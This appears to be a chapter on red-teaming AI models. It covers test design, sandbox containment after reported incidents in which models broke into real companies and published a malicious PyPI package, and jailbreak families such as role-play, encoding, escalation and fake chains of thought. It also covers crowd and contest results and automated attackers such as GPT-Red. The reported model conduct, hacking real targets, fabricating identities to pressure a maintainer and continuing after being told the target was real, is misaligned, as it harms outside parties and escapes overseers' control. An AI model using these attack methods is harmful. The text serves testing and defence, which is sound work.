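The organisers recruit people whose expertise fits the threat model, then tell them what the product does, what safeguards it has, which risks to look for and how to record what they find. More detailed instructions make testers' results easier to compare, but they also make testers less likely to find something the planners did not expect.

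The software testers use also influences what they find. With a programming interface, a tester can send thousands of prompts automatically. The ordinary chat window is slower but shows what a customer would see. OpenAI has also used a platform that displays several answers side by side and has testers answer set questions about them. This produces structured data but can steer testers into narrow tasks, whereas a chat window would let them explore more freely.

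OpenAI usually asks for findings in a fixed format. Each report contains the prompt and output, or the whole conversation, plus the type of harm, a severity rating and the reasons for it. If a pharmacist testing a chatbot writes only that it "gave bad advice about doses", the developer can't reproduce the problem or judge its urgency. She should also note the model version, its settings and how many times she tried, because the same prompt can produce different answers. A consistent format also makes it easier to turn findings into automated tests. Ahmad and colleagues expect the format to need more detail as testers hold longer conversations and models use more tools.

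Organisers also need to decide who may see the reports, since a new jailbreak could help criminals if it leaked before the developer had fixed it. Early access can also give testers an unfair advantage if they do research or run businesses in the same field. Attackers may target the testers' own computers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers tried unsuccessfully to reach its internal data. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it increased its spending on security.

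### Keeping a test contained

Besides producing harmful text as a chatbot can, an agent under test can attack someone, so testers run agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sandbox by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. The models then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

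Two days later, Anthropic began to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and on 30 July it reported that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional organisation's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside company, had built the environments. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The prompts did not limit where Claude could look for the text. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website.

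In that exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional target and attacked the real company instead. It took passwords and other credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. In the remaining case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real.

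The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not noticed the intrusion, and neither had Anthropic. In a letter to the company, the office of US Representative Casar complained that the earliest breach had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the breaches.

The delay was in fact longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) disclosed a fourth breach, from January, which the company's first search had missed. Anthropic had then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. All four breaches happened in environments built by the same partner.

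Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the breaches closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude kept describing the real internet as part of the exercise in its reasoning. In September Anthropic wrote that it had inferred too much about the models' beliefs from what they had written. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from several points in the PyPI exercise, each time adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable.

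A separate test in July suggests that the false statement in the prompt was not the only cause of the problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity exercise. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model failed at its assigned task, then submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The attack failed. When the institute investigated afterwards, the model often continued even after being told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

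Planners therefore need barriers that work whatever the model concludes about its situation. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck said in SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* that "a model's own judgement is not a containment control".

Anthropic paused its external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its internal ones, while it added more barriers. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) reports that both had resumed under new rules. Sandboxes now have no internet access by default. Before every evaluation, evaluators should confirm this and have the model try to escape the sandbox, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. They must also check that the task can be solved, because an agent given an impossible task tends to look for another way to complete it, possibly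 outside the permitted area.

The prompt must list the permitted targets and actions. It should also tell the model not to use the internet, rather than say there is no connection, because the instruction still applies if the sandbox is misconfigured. A monitoring program watches each run live, and stops it and alerts a person if the model leaves the permitted area. Anthropic has asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to follow these practices.

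No single measure would be enough. Anthropic believes working isolation would have prevented all four of its breaches, but OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox that was meant to be sealed. Clearer instructions help only if the model follows them. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how well these rates predict their behaviour on real systems.

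Monitoring has a similar weakness. Some monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to classify its actions as part of a simulation. But Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the kinds of behaviour seen in the breaches.

Some exercises still need an internet connection to be realistic. For these, Anthropic works with the outside evaluators to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds. The more safeguards planners remove from a model, the more the test's safety depends on the test environment. The filters on Anthropic's public models would have blocked the three breaches it reported in July, but the testers had left them off to see what the models could do.

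## How people find flaws by hand

A person testing a model by hand usually guesses why it refuses or errs, writes an input to test the guess, reads the output, revises the guess and repeats. Once an input makes the model fail, she changes it one part at a time to learn which parts the failure depends on. A tester in a hurry may skip this step, but the developer needs it, because blocking the exact wording of one input can leave the underlying flaw in place.

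### Getting a model to give up a secret word

Suppose a tester writes a system prompt telling a model never to reveal the secret word, "marmalade". *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) describes a tester who built an exercise of this kind. He wrote the system prompt himself, including the answer the model had to protect, so he could tell whether an attack had worked. A tester who doesn't know the secret might mistake a word the model made up for a leak.

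The tester first asks for the forbidden word, and the model refuses. She guesses that it recognises direct requests, so she asks for a short poem about the thing it isn't allowed to mention. The model writes four lines about oranges, sugar and toast, which never include the word "marmalade" but would let any reader guess it. The model has arguably followed its instruction literally, but the poem would have revealed the word if it were a password, so the tester has to decide what the instruction was for.

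Next she asks for a description in plain prose instead of a poem. If that gives the word away too, the verse made no difference, and the likely weakness is that the model withholds the word but not its meaning. She repeats the test with "Tuesday" as the secret, in case marmalade is unusually easy to describe. She starts new conversations, because an earlier refusal may influence later answers, and sends each version ten times to allow for chance. Then she adds a ban on hints to the system prompt. If the model stops describing the word in prose but still writes the poem, the verse does matter, and she needs a new guess.

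In practice, people usually test models unsystematically. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed had no system for recording their prompts or the model's answers, though many thought they should have one. One described falling into a trance of trial and error for an hour or two. Outside professional teams, most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack and stopped when the output seemed good enough. Experienced testers relied on intuition to choose what to try next. These habits are fine for casual experiments, but they make it hard to write a report that lets a developer reproduce the flaw.

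### Who the early red-teamers were

The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The researchers approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each to suggest others. They spoke to 28 people, including research scientists, a penetration tester, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. They also asked interviewees to share their screens and attack a model live, since people often cannot explain a skill without using it.

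The activity had no settled name. Six interviewees called it prompt engineering and four called it red-teaming, while others suggested "scrying" and "alchemy". The researchers chose "red teaming" because of five features they found in the interviews:

- **It seeks limits.** The tester wants the model to do something its creators did not want.
- **It is not malicious.** Interviewees mostly wanted to satisfy their curiosity, have fun or warn people about risks.
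- **It is manual.** People write the prompts.
- **It is a team effort.** Testers copied and adapted one another's prompts in public, and even professional red-teamers collected ideas from Twitter.
- **It takes an "alchemist mindset".** Testers mix things together and see what happens, often without a theory of why it should work.

Two of these features partly reflect whom and what the researchers chose to study. They looked for people who shared their attacks openly, and had to rely on what those people said about their own intentions. They also excluded automated attacks because they were interested in what people do. The study is therefore good evidence of how a particular community worked, but it cannot show that red-teaming has to be manual.

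### Five families of attack

Inie and colleagues identified 12 strategies and 35 techniques from the interviews, and sorted the strategies into five families. A strategy is a general approach, such as role-play, and a technique is a specific way of carrying it out. Each family works largely because of how developers train models.

| Family | Strategies | What the attacks exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Code and encoding, prompt injection, styling | Safety training covers some ways of writing a request better than others |
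| Rhetoric | Persuasion and manipulation, Socratic questioning | Models learn from human conversation, and training rewards helpfulness |
| Possible worlds | Emulation, world-building | Models tend to keep their answers consistent with the setting they are given |
| Fictionalising | Switching genre, re-storying, role-play | Models have learned what a genre or character calls for |
| Stratagems | Scattershot, meta-prompting | Outputs vary by chance, and a model can help to plan an attack on itself |

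In a language attack, the tester keeps the meaning of a request and changes its form. A model that refuses a request in plain English may answer it when it is written as computer code, if the model's safety training contained few examples like that. Language attacks also include prompt injection, defined broadly enough to cover a user's message that poses as an instruction from the developer. This disguise is possible because the model receives both as tokens. Small changes in style also seemed to matter. One interviewee wrote to models as a professor would write to a student, with careful spelling, and mentioned speculation that bad questions on the internet tend to attract bad answers.

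Rhetorical attacks use methods that also work on people. One is escalation, in which the tester asks for something small and then for slightly more each time. An interviewee began by asking a model how to get more paper clips, moved on to a thousand tons and then a million tons, and finally tried to get a plan for turning all matter on Earth into paper clips. No request went much further than the last, so a test that sends a single message per conversation would miss this attack. Another method, Socratic questioning, is used to expose bias. The tester refers to a group indirectly, for example through a religious symbol or a place, and pretends to be naive. Because she uses no slurs, the model has no obvious reason to refuse, and its answer may reveal a stereotype.

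In a possible-worlds attack, the tester describes a place where the usual rules do not apply. One interviewee had a model act as a computer. When an imaginary website failed to load, he told the model to imagine that it worked. Fictionalising attacks borrow an existing genre or character instead of inventing a new world. One interviewee got instructions for raising the dead by asking for a poem. A developer cannot simply train a model to refuse all such requests, because novelists and game designers make them too.

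A tester who uses stratagems takes advantage of how the software works. She can regenerate an answer until chance produces a different one, or raise the temperature to make unusual answers more likely. She can also start a new conversation, because the earlier text in the old one keeps influencing the model. One interviewee said that once a model has put werewolves in a story, the only way to get rid of them is to undo the text until they are gone. In meta-prompting, the tester asks the model for help, such as by asking what it would say if it had no restrictions.

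The families overlap. In one well-known jailbreak, the user asks a model to play a late grandmother who told bedtime stories about her factory job. Inie and colleagues classify it as rhetoric, because the story distracts the model from what it is revealing, but the attack also relies on role-play. The list is therefore more useful for suggesting what to try next than for counting how often each kind of attack works.

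Techniques stop working sooner than strategies. A technique often depends on a particular phrase, format or character, and a developer who sees it online can train the model against it or filter it out. The interviewees watched this happen from week to week during the study, and by the time of publication many of their techniques no longer worked on the most popular models. Strategies depend on more general abilities that developers want to keep, such as following a story or doing what the user asks. One interviewee predicted that attacks relying on real ambiguity about what is appropriate would outlast those that tell the model to disregard its instructions.

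### What a crowd finds when left to explore

One person tends to return to the attacks and topics she knows. One remedy is to recruit more people and let each explore. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues tried this at Anthropic for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), with 324 US crowdworkers. Most came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

The instructions were deliberately loose. Workers talked with an AI assistant about a topic of their choice and tried to make it say something offensive or harmful. After each message they saw two answers and picked the worse one, which gave them two chances to catch a failure. They made 38,961 attacks and rated their own success from 0 to 4 after each one.

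The design was also an experiment. The researchers assigned each worker at random to one of 12 models without revealing which. The models came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion weights, and four types:

- A plain language model, given one example of a conversation to imitate.
- The same model, given 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation.
- A model that wrote 16 answers, from which a separate scoring model chose the two least harmful. This method is called rejection sampling.
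- A model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, using the same kind of scoring model.

When the scoring model judged the conversations, the models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other three types showed no trend with size. But the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any of the four types. The scoring model's judgments are weak evidence here because developers had trained the reinforcement learning models to earn high scores from it, and larger models may have been better at earning them. The finding that size helps, given the right training, is therefore less certain than the scores alone suggest.

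Rejection sampling made models of every size hard to attack, though the researchers thought this was partly because the models gave evasive answers. The 14 good examples made no noticeable difference, which surprised the researchers because the same method had looked effective in earlier tests with fixed prompts. They suggested that the fixed prompts were less adversarial than a person who can respond to what the model says.

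The crowdworkers tried a narrower range of attacks than their number suggests. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, although Ganguli and colleagues found that adjusting for this did not significantly change their main results. Some workers, who were paid for each set of conversations, reused a template that asked for an insult starting with a given letter and aimed at a given group. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code, even though their training data included code. Anthropic's staff got harmful answers by asking a model to play a malevolent character, an attack missing from the crowd's data.

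Workers also could not always tell whether they had succeeded. Someone who asks for instructions for making a drug needs to know chemistry to judge the answer. In 916 attacks, workers tried to extract personal information. Some of the addresses they obtained were neither real nor accurate, but unlike the tester with the secret word, the workers had nothing to check the answers against.

### Covering the ground on purpose

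One person Inie and colleagues interviewed used a grid to avoid such gaps. He listed 10 or 20 angles of attack along one side and groups of people along the other, sorted by attributes such as race, gender, age and disability. Filling in every cell shows whether a model fails more often on gender than on race, for example. Twenty angles and seven attributes make 140 combinations to try, and an empty cell marks one that nobody has tested. But the grid leaves out any harm that its maker did not think of.

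Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, developed this idea into a full method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "SocioTechnical Approach to Red teaming". A program generates each tester's instructions by combining up to five elements:

- the rule that the tester should try to make the model break
- how aggressively to attack, from low to high
- the use to imitate, such as looking up information
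- a topic, which the tester chooses before starting
- for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target, defined by race, gender or both

In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations with a Google model this way. They still wrote their own messages and could follow up on any of the model's responses, so the method fits the definition of red-teaming as an open-ended search.

STAR also matches annotators to the harms they judge. Medical professionals judged conversations about medicine, and fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. When a tester had targeted a demographic group, members of that group judged the conversation. Two annotators rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their reasons. If their ratings differed by two points or more, a third person read both explanations and gave a separate judgement.

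Matching annotators to the targeted group made a difference to how they judged hate speech. Members of the group found that the model had broken the rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other annotators. On stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a gap that could be due to chance. Members were more likely to object to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. The combined rate was 45% for members, but the paper gives the rate for other annotators as 30% in its text and 39% in its table, which makes the combined result harder to interpret.

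Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people are better at getting a model to produce harmful output about their own group. Members of the group carried out half of the attacks and outsiders the other half, with no significant difference in success. A team with limited resources would therefore do better to match its judges, rather than its attackers, to the targeted group, at least for hate speech.

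When the instructions combined race and gender, testers found that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men, though it showed no significant difference by race or gender alone. With loose instructions, they might never have had enough conversations about each combination to find this.

To compare coverage, the researchers took samples of between 3,165 and 3,976 conversations from four sources and sorted them by theme. The sources were Anthropic's data, the 2023 DEF CON contest, STAR, and real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. Some of the themes were:

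| Theme | Anthropic | DEF CON 2023 | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with malicious acts | 797 | 35 | 39 | 13 |
| Gender and race bias, women | 140 | 45 | 1,013 | 65 |
| Passwords and account security | 9 | 476 | 10 | 83 |
| Advice and recommendations | 20 | 16 | 52 | 954 |
| Image analysis and software | 1 | 11 | 0 | 426 |

Weidinger and colleagues conclude that loose instructions do not give broader coverage than detailed ones. The comparison supports this only weakly, because the exercises used different models and had different aims, and the DEF CON contestants worked on assigned tasks. The table is stronger evidence that all three exercises missed much of what bothers ordinary users. STAR did not let testers upload files, which may explain some of what it missed. Users' flags are also incomplete, since someone who gets a model's help with a crime is unlikely to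 flag the response.

### Public contests

A contest can bring in far more people than a developer could hire. At DEF CON in 2023, 2,244 people exchanged more than 165,000 messages with the models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each contestant had 50 minutes and 21 tasks.

Contestants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that judges accepted 76% of the submissions showing faulty maths, 61% of those showing false geography and 45% of those showing false legal information. Contestants had more trouble getting chatbots to break their own rules. They chose what to submit, and sent in only about one attempt for every 61 messages, so the acceptance rates don't measure how often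 the chatbots make errors. The contest showed that people could readily find errors in 50 minutes, but they had little time to work out what an error depended on.

The organisers changed the design in 2024. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes how participants practised reporting flaws in one model instead of looking for single prompts that worked on several. They had to find flaws in OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, that were not covered by its model card, a document describing what a model can do and how it may fail. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 people took part, and that a panel from OLMo's safety programme paid those who showed that the public needed to know more. One strange answer would rarely show this, so participants had a reason to look for patterns. But the results apply to only one model, and its makers judged them.

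Both events mainly tested what models say. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan AI, which runs an online arena for red-teaming, held a contest that tested what agents do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent worked as a clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and contestants tried to make it reveal another patient's data. The tools and patients were simulated. An automated judge gave the first verdict, and contestants could appeal to human experts.

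More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and contestants broke every model on every type of behaviour they targeted. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. Overall, about 3.4% of individual attempts succeeded. The session rates are higher because one session could contain many attempts.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them again on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With 10 attempts per behaviour, most models failed on nearly every behaviour. This shows how far a good collection of attacks can be reused, but it is little evidence of how often a new attack would work, because the organisers had already discarded the attacks that failed.

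The contest also bears on Anthropic's earlier finding about model size, because GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and did better on tests of ability but was not correspondingly harder to attack. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, found a similarly weak relationship between ability and resistance across 13 models in a later Gray Swan contest. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, though, the more capable models resisted attacks better. The researchers conclude that a developer's training methods probably matter more than a model's general ability.

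This later contest was narrower because contestants could only plant instructions in material that the agent would read, such as an email. In most scenarios, they also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack. The 464 participants made 271,588 different attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drop from 27.1% in 2025 doesn't show that agents had become safer, because the new rates count attempts instead of sessions and contestants usually had to hide the attack as well.

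Contestants also had advantages that few criminals would have. They saw the whole conversation before planting their instructions and knew exactly which action they needed the agent to take. But they could attack only once per conversation and could not adapt to the agent's reply. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are to single-step attacks, and warn against reading them as the risk in real use.

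The winning attacks partly support the prediction that strategies outlast techniques. In the most reusable one, the attacker told the agent that it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Versions that differed by only a few words worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This attack uses the possible-worlds strategy that interviewees described to Inie and colleagues three years earlier. But cruder attacks also kept working longer than the interviewee expected. In the 2025 contest, variants of a fake system prompt had broken every model.

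Attacks that beat a well-defended model tended to work on other models too. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the rest, while none of the attacks that beat the open-weight model Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. A tester looking for a widespread weakness may therefore learn more from a few successes against a strong model than from hundreds against a weak one.

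Even in a contest of this size, a few people had a large influence. Each of the four most widely reusable groups of attacks came entirely from a different person. Most models faced a similar number of contestants (130 to 160), so the ranking probably reflects real differences between the models. But a model's record depends partly on whether someone with the right idea happened to attack it. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists several further rounds of the contest in 2026, which allow for new contestants and new attacks.

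## How programs search for flaws

A program can try far more attacks than a person, so its results depend less on who takes part in a test. But someone must first define a failure precisely enough for software to detect it. And a program rewarded only for success tends to find one attack that works and repeat it.

### The search and its parts

Let $x$ be an input, $y$ an output that the target gives with probability $p(y \mid x)$, and $J(x, y)$ a judge's score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (a clear failure). The program looks for the input with the highest average score:

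$$\max_x \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p(y \mid x)}\big[J(x, y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x) \le B \ \text{ and } \ x \in P$$

The average matters because the same input can produce different outputs. If the program sends an input ten times and the judge scores three answers 1 and seven answers 0, the estimate is 0.3. $C(x)$ is the number of queries or the computing time needed to find the input, and $B$ is the limit on it. $P$ is the set of plausible inputs, the ones that the attacker or user in the threat model could send. For instance, a scammer can send an email to someone's assistant but cannot rewrite its system prompt.

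Lin and colleagues divide any such search into three parts. The state space is everything the program may try, which can be whole prompts or only suffixes, short strings that it adds to the end of a request. The search goal is what the program tries to achieve. A direct goal is a harmful output, while a proxy goal is something easier to measure that often accompanies one. The search operation is how the program gets from one attempt to the next. The main methods fit this scheme as follows:

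| Method | State space | Usual search goal | Search operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | Prompts built from known jailbreaks | Proxy: disguise the request | Combine templates and insert a topic |
| Genetic mutation | Prompts or suffixes | Proxy: disguise the request | Mix parts of good attacks, change them at random, keep the best |
| Attacking language model | Whole prompts | Direct: the judge's score | Rewrite the prompt after reading earlier results |
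| Reinforcement learning | Prompts or suffixes | Direct: the judge's score | Adjust the attacking model's weights towards attacks that score well |
| Gradient search | Mostly suffixes | Proxy: an answer that begins by agreeing | Swap the tokens that calculation marks as promising |

Templates take little computation, and a program can add each success to its library, but its attacks stay close to tricks that people have already found. An attacking language model is less constrained. In a method called PAIR, the attacker starts with a plain request, then uses the target's refusal and the judge's feedback to write a less direct version. Its weights don't change, so it starts afresh with the next request. Reinforcement learning updates the weights, so the attacker can apply what it learned from one request to another.

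Gradient search needs white-box access. The best-known version, greedy coordinate gradient, adds a suffix to a harmful request and uses the target's weights to estimate which token swaps would make the model more likely to begin its answer with an agreeing phrase. It tries the most promising swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. It targets the opening phrase because it can calculate how a small change in the suffix affects that phrase's probability, which it cannot easily do for a judge's verdict on a finished answer. The method is close to reverse engineering because it uses the model's internal numbers, but it doesn't explain why the attacks it finds work.

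Proxy goals speed up a search but can mislead it. Lin and colleagues note that making a request more convoluted helps much more against some models than others. A direct goal avoids this problem but depends on the judge, and the program may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

### DeepMind's four ways of writing questions

The automated attack on DeepMind's Gopher was an early demonstration that a language model could do the searching. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used Gopher, which has 280 billion weights, to write the questions as well as to answer them. The scorer, a smaller model, estimated the probability $r$ that each answer was offensive. The researchers compared four ways of writing the questions:

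- **Zero-shot generation.** The model continued a numbered list of questions to ask someone. It wrote 500,000 different questions, and 18,444 of them (3.7%) drew offensive answers.
- **Few-shot generation.** The researchers put five of those questions into the list as examples, choosing each with a probability proportional to $e^{r/0.1}$. A question with a score of 0.9 was therefore about 3,000 times as likely to appear as one with a score of 0.1.
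- **Supervised learning.** They trained the model to imitate the questions that had already drawn offensive answers.
- **Reinforcement learning.** They rewarded the model for each offensive answer, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier way of writing. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of its questions drew offensive answers.

Few-shot generation drew offensive answers more often than zero-shot generation, and its questions were about as varied. Supervised learning drew offensive answers about as often as few-shot generation, but its questions were less varied.

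The two success rates measure different things. The 3.7% comes from questions that nobody had tuned to provoke the chatbot. Only 2.3% of those questions were offensive themselves, so the result shows that polite small talk could draw offensive replies, which matters to ordinary users. The 40% shows how much worse the chatbot behaved once an attacker had learned its weaknesses. Neither rate measures how often real users would have received an offensive answer, because a language model wrote the questions.

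The researchers also compared these questions with ones written by people who were paid to provoke chatbots. Reinforcement learning with a stronger penalty produced questions about as varied as the human ones and about as likely to draw an offensive answer. The human questions contained offensive language more often, 36% of the time compared with at most 19% for reinforcement learning.

By changing the prompt or the judge, Perez and colleagues also found that the chatbot sometimes gave out real phone numbers as its own and repeated private training data. Questions about some groups of people drew more offensive answers than questions about others, and in longer conversations, one offensive answer made further ones more likely. But the researchers warn that a language model's own biases limit the questions it writes, so a test that finds no flaws covers only the kinds of question the model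 asked.

### Why a successful attacker repeats itself

The attacker reached its 40% success rate mostly by repeating variations of one question. Of its questions, 78% contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

This follows from the reward. If the attacker writes input $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$ and that input succeeds with probability $s(x)$, its expected reward is

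$$\sum_x \pi(x)\, s(x)$$

The attacker's average reward is a weighted average of its attacks' success rates, so it can never exceed the rate of the best attack. If three attacks succeed 90%, 85% and 80% of the time, an attacker that uses them equally averages 0.85, while one that uses only the best averages 0.90. Training therefore pushes the attacker to drop the other two, though a developer would rather know about all three weaknesses. The penalty that Perez and colleagues used slows this down by keeping the attacker close to its original behavior, but it does not reward the attacker for finding anything new.

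OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) reports that automated attackers tend either to repeat known strategies or to produce novel attacks that don't work.

### Rewarding variety

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI split the search for flaws into two steps. First, a language model wrote thousands of specific goals, each with its own yes-or-no test. One harmless goal was to make the target model urge its user to exercise daily, and an attack passed the test if the target's answer did so. Then the researchers trained an attacking model, giving it five attempts at each goal and rewarding it for attacks that both worked and differed from its earlier attempts.

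To compare two attacks, software turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how similar the lists are. The diversity reward for a new attack $p_T$ depends on the most similar earlier attack:

$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t<T} \operatorname{sim}(p_t, p_T)$$

The full reward multiplies this by the success score and by a penalty for long attacks. Ignoring length, suppose the attacker has already found one good attack and is choosing among three new ones:

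| New attack | Success | Similarity to closest earlier attack | Diversity reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy of the good attack | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Different and fairly effective | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Unrelated and useless | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The different attack now gets eight times the reward of the near-copy, although it works less often. Multiplying the scores also means the attacker gets no reward for nonsense. Adding them would have given the useless attack a reward of 1 and the near-copy only 0.95.

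Two attacks can use the same trick on different subjects, for example by asking for satirical newspaper columns about different crimes. Beutel and colleagues therefore subtract the part of each embedding that reflects the goal and compare the rest, which mostly reflects style. They added the length penalty because an attacker can make its attacks look different by padding them with arbitrary text.

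They tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time. These are the results for jailbreaks, averaged over ten attempts per goal:

| Attacker | Attacks that succeeded | Variety overall | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, without training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success alone | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Full method | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The attacker kept most of its success and recovered much of its variety. But an attack counted as a success here if OpenAI's moderation software flagged the answer. When the researchers checked whether answers fulfilled the specific goals, the success rate was only 3% for the attackers trained to make several varied attempts. The success score in this experiment was the average of the moderation score and the goal's own test, so an attacker could score well on moderation while ignoring the goal, and it often did. The results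 for prompt injections are better evidence that the attacker can pursue many different goals, because the goal's test was the only measure of success. The full method succeeded in 35% of attempts, compared with 2% without training.

The measure of variety has weaknesses too. An earlier method that rewarded novelty scored fairly well on it, yet its attacks looked much alike to people. *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards based on past attacks can encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues. Results also varied considerably between training runs, so a team would need several runs to tell whether a change to the reward had helped.

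### GPT-Red's training

OpenAI later used a different way to discourage repetition, which was to train the attacker against many opponents that also improved. On 15 July 2026 it announced GPT-Red, a model for finding prompt injections that it uses only internally. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe its training as self-play, in which an attacker and its defenders learn by competing. Each round has seven steps:

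1. The training software picks a task, such as finding a document or fixing code, and a defender to carry it out.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plant something, such as one search result, and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender send out private data.
3. GPT-Red sees the user's latest message and the original content of that place. It writes an attack, tries it on the defender, studies the result and revises the attack.
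4. It submits a final version. Automatic checks give it no reward if the attack breaks the rules, for instance by changing something a real outsider could not reach.
5. The software plants the attack, and the defender carries on with its task.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting and for completing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models.

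The defender has to complete the task because it could otherwise win by refusing to do anything. As the defender learns to resist one attack, that attack stops earning rewards and GPT-Red must find another.

The researchers built the simulated settings by adapting tasks that OpenAI already used to train its models' ordinary skills. Defenders browsed the web, read emails and calendars, called other software and wrote code. The private data was simulated. In some settings the attack was a picture, such as an altered receipt or an advertisement on a web page.

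In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With several defenders that each resisted different attacks, it had to look for the weaknesses of each. The researchers checked this by training an early attacker against nine models, then trying each attack that had succeeded against one model on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them to individual models.

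The researchers also found that an untrained attacker succeeded more often when it could see the results of its earlier attempts than when it made the same number of separate attempts. This advantage grew with the number of attempts. For the final version, they started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent commercial model.

### What GPT-Red found

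Early in training, GPT-Red mostly told defenders to ignore their instructions. Later it found an attack that the researchers call a fake chain of thought, in which planted text imitates the notes a reasoning model writes to itself. The defender then treats an outsider's instruction as its own earlier conclusion. This attack exploits the same underlying weakness as other prompt injections.

OpenAI presented this attack as new, but MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports that outside researchers found a very similar one around the same time, as part of a winning entry in a red-teaming contest. OpenAI says GPT-Red found the attack before the researchers first described theirs, and has added their work to its paper.

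GPT-Red also attacked a real product, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents as well, and cancel another customer's order. To change the prices, GPT-Red pretended to be a trusted administrator. This is evidence that attacks developed in a simulation can work outside it, though GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a close copy to practise on, which many criminals would lack.

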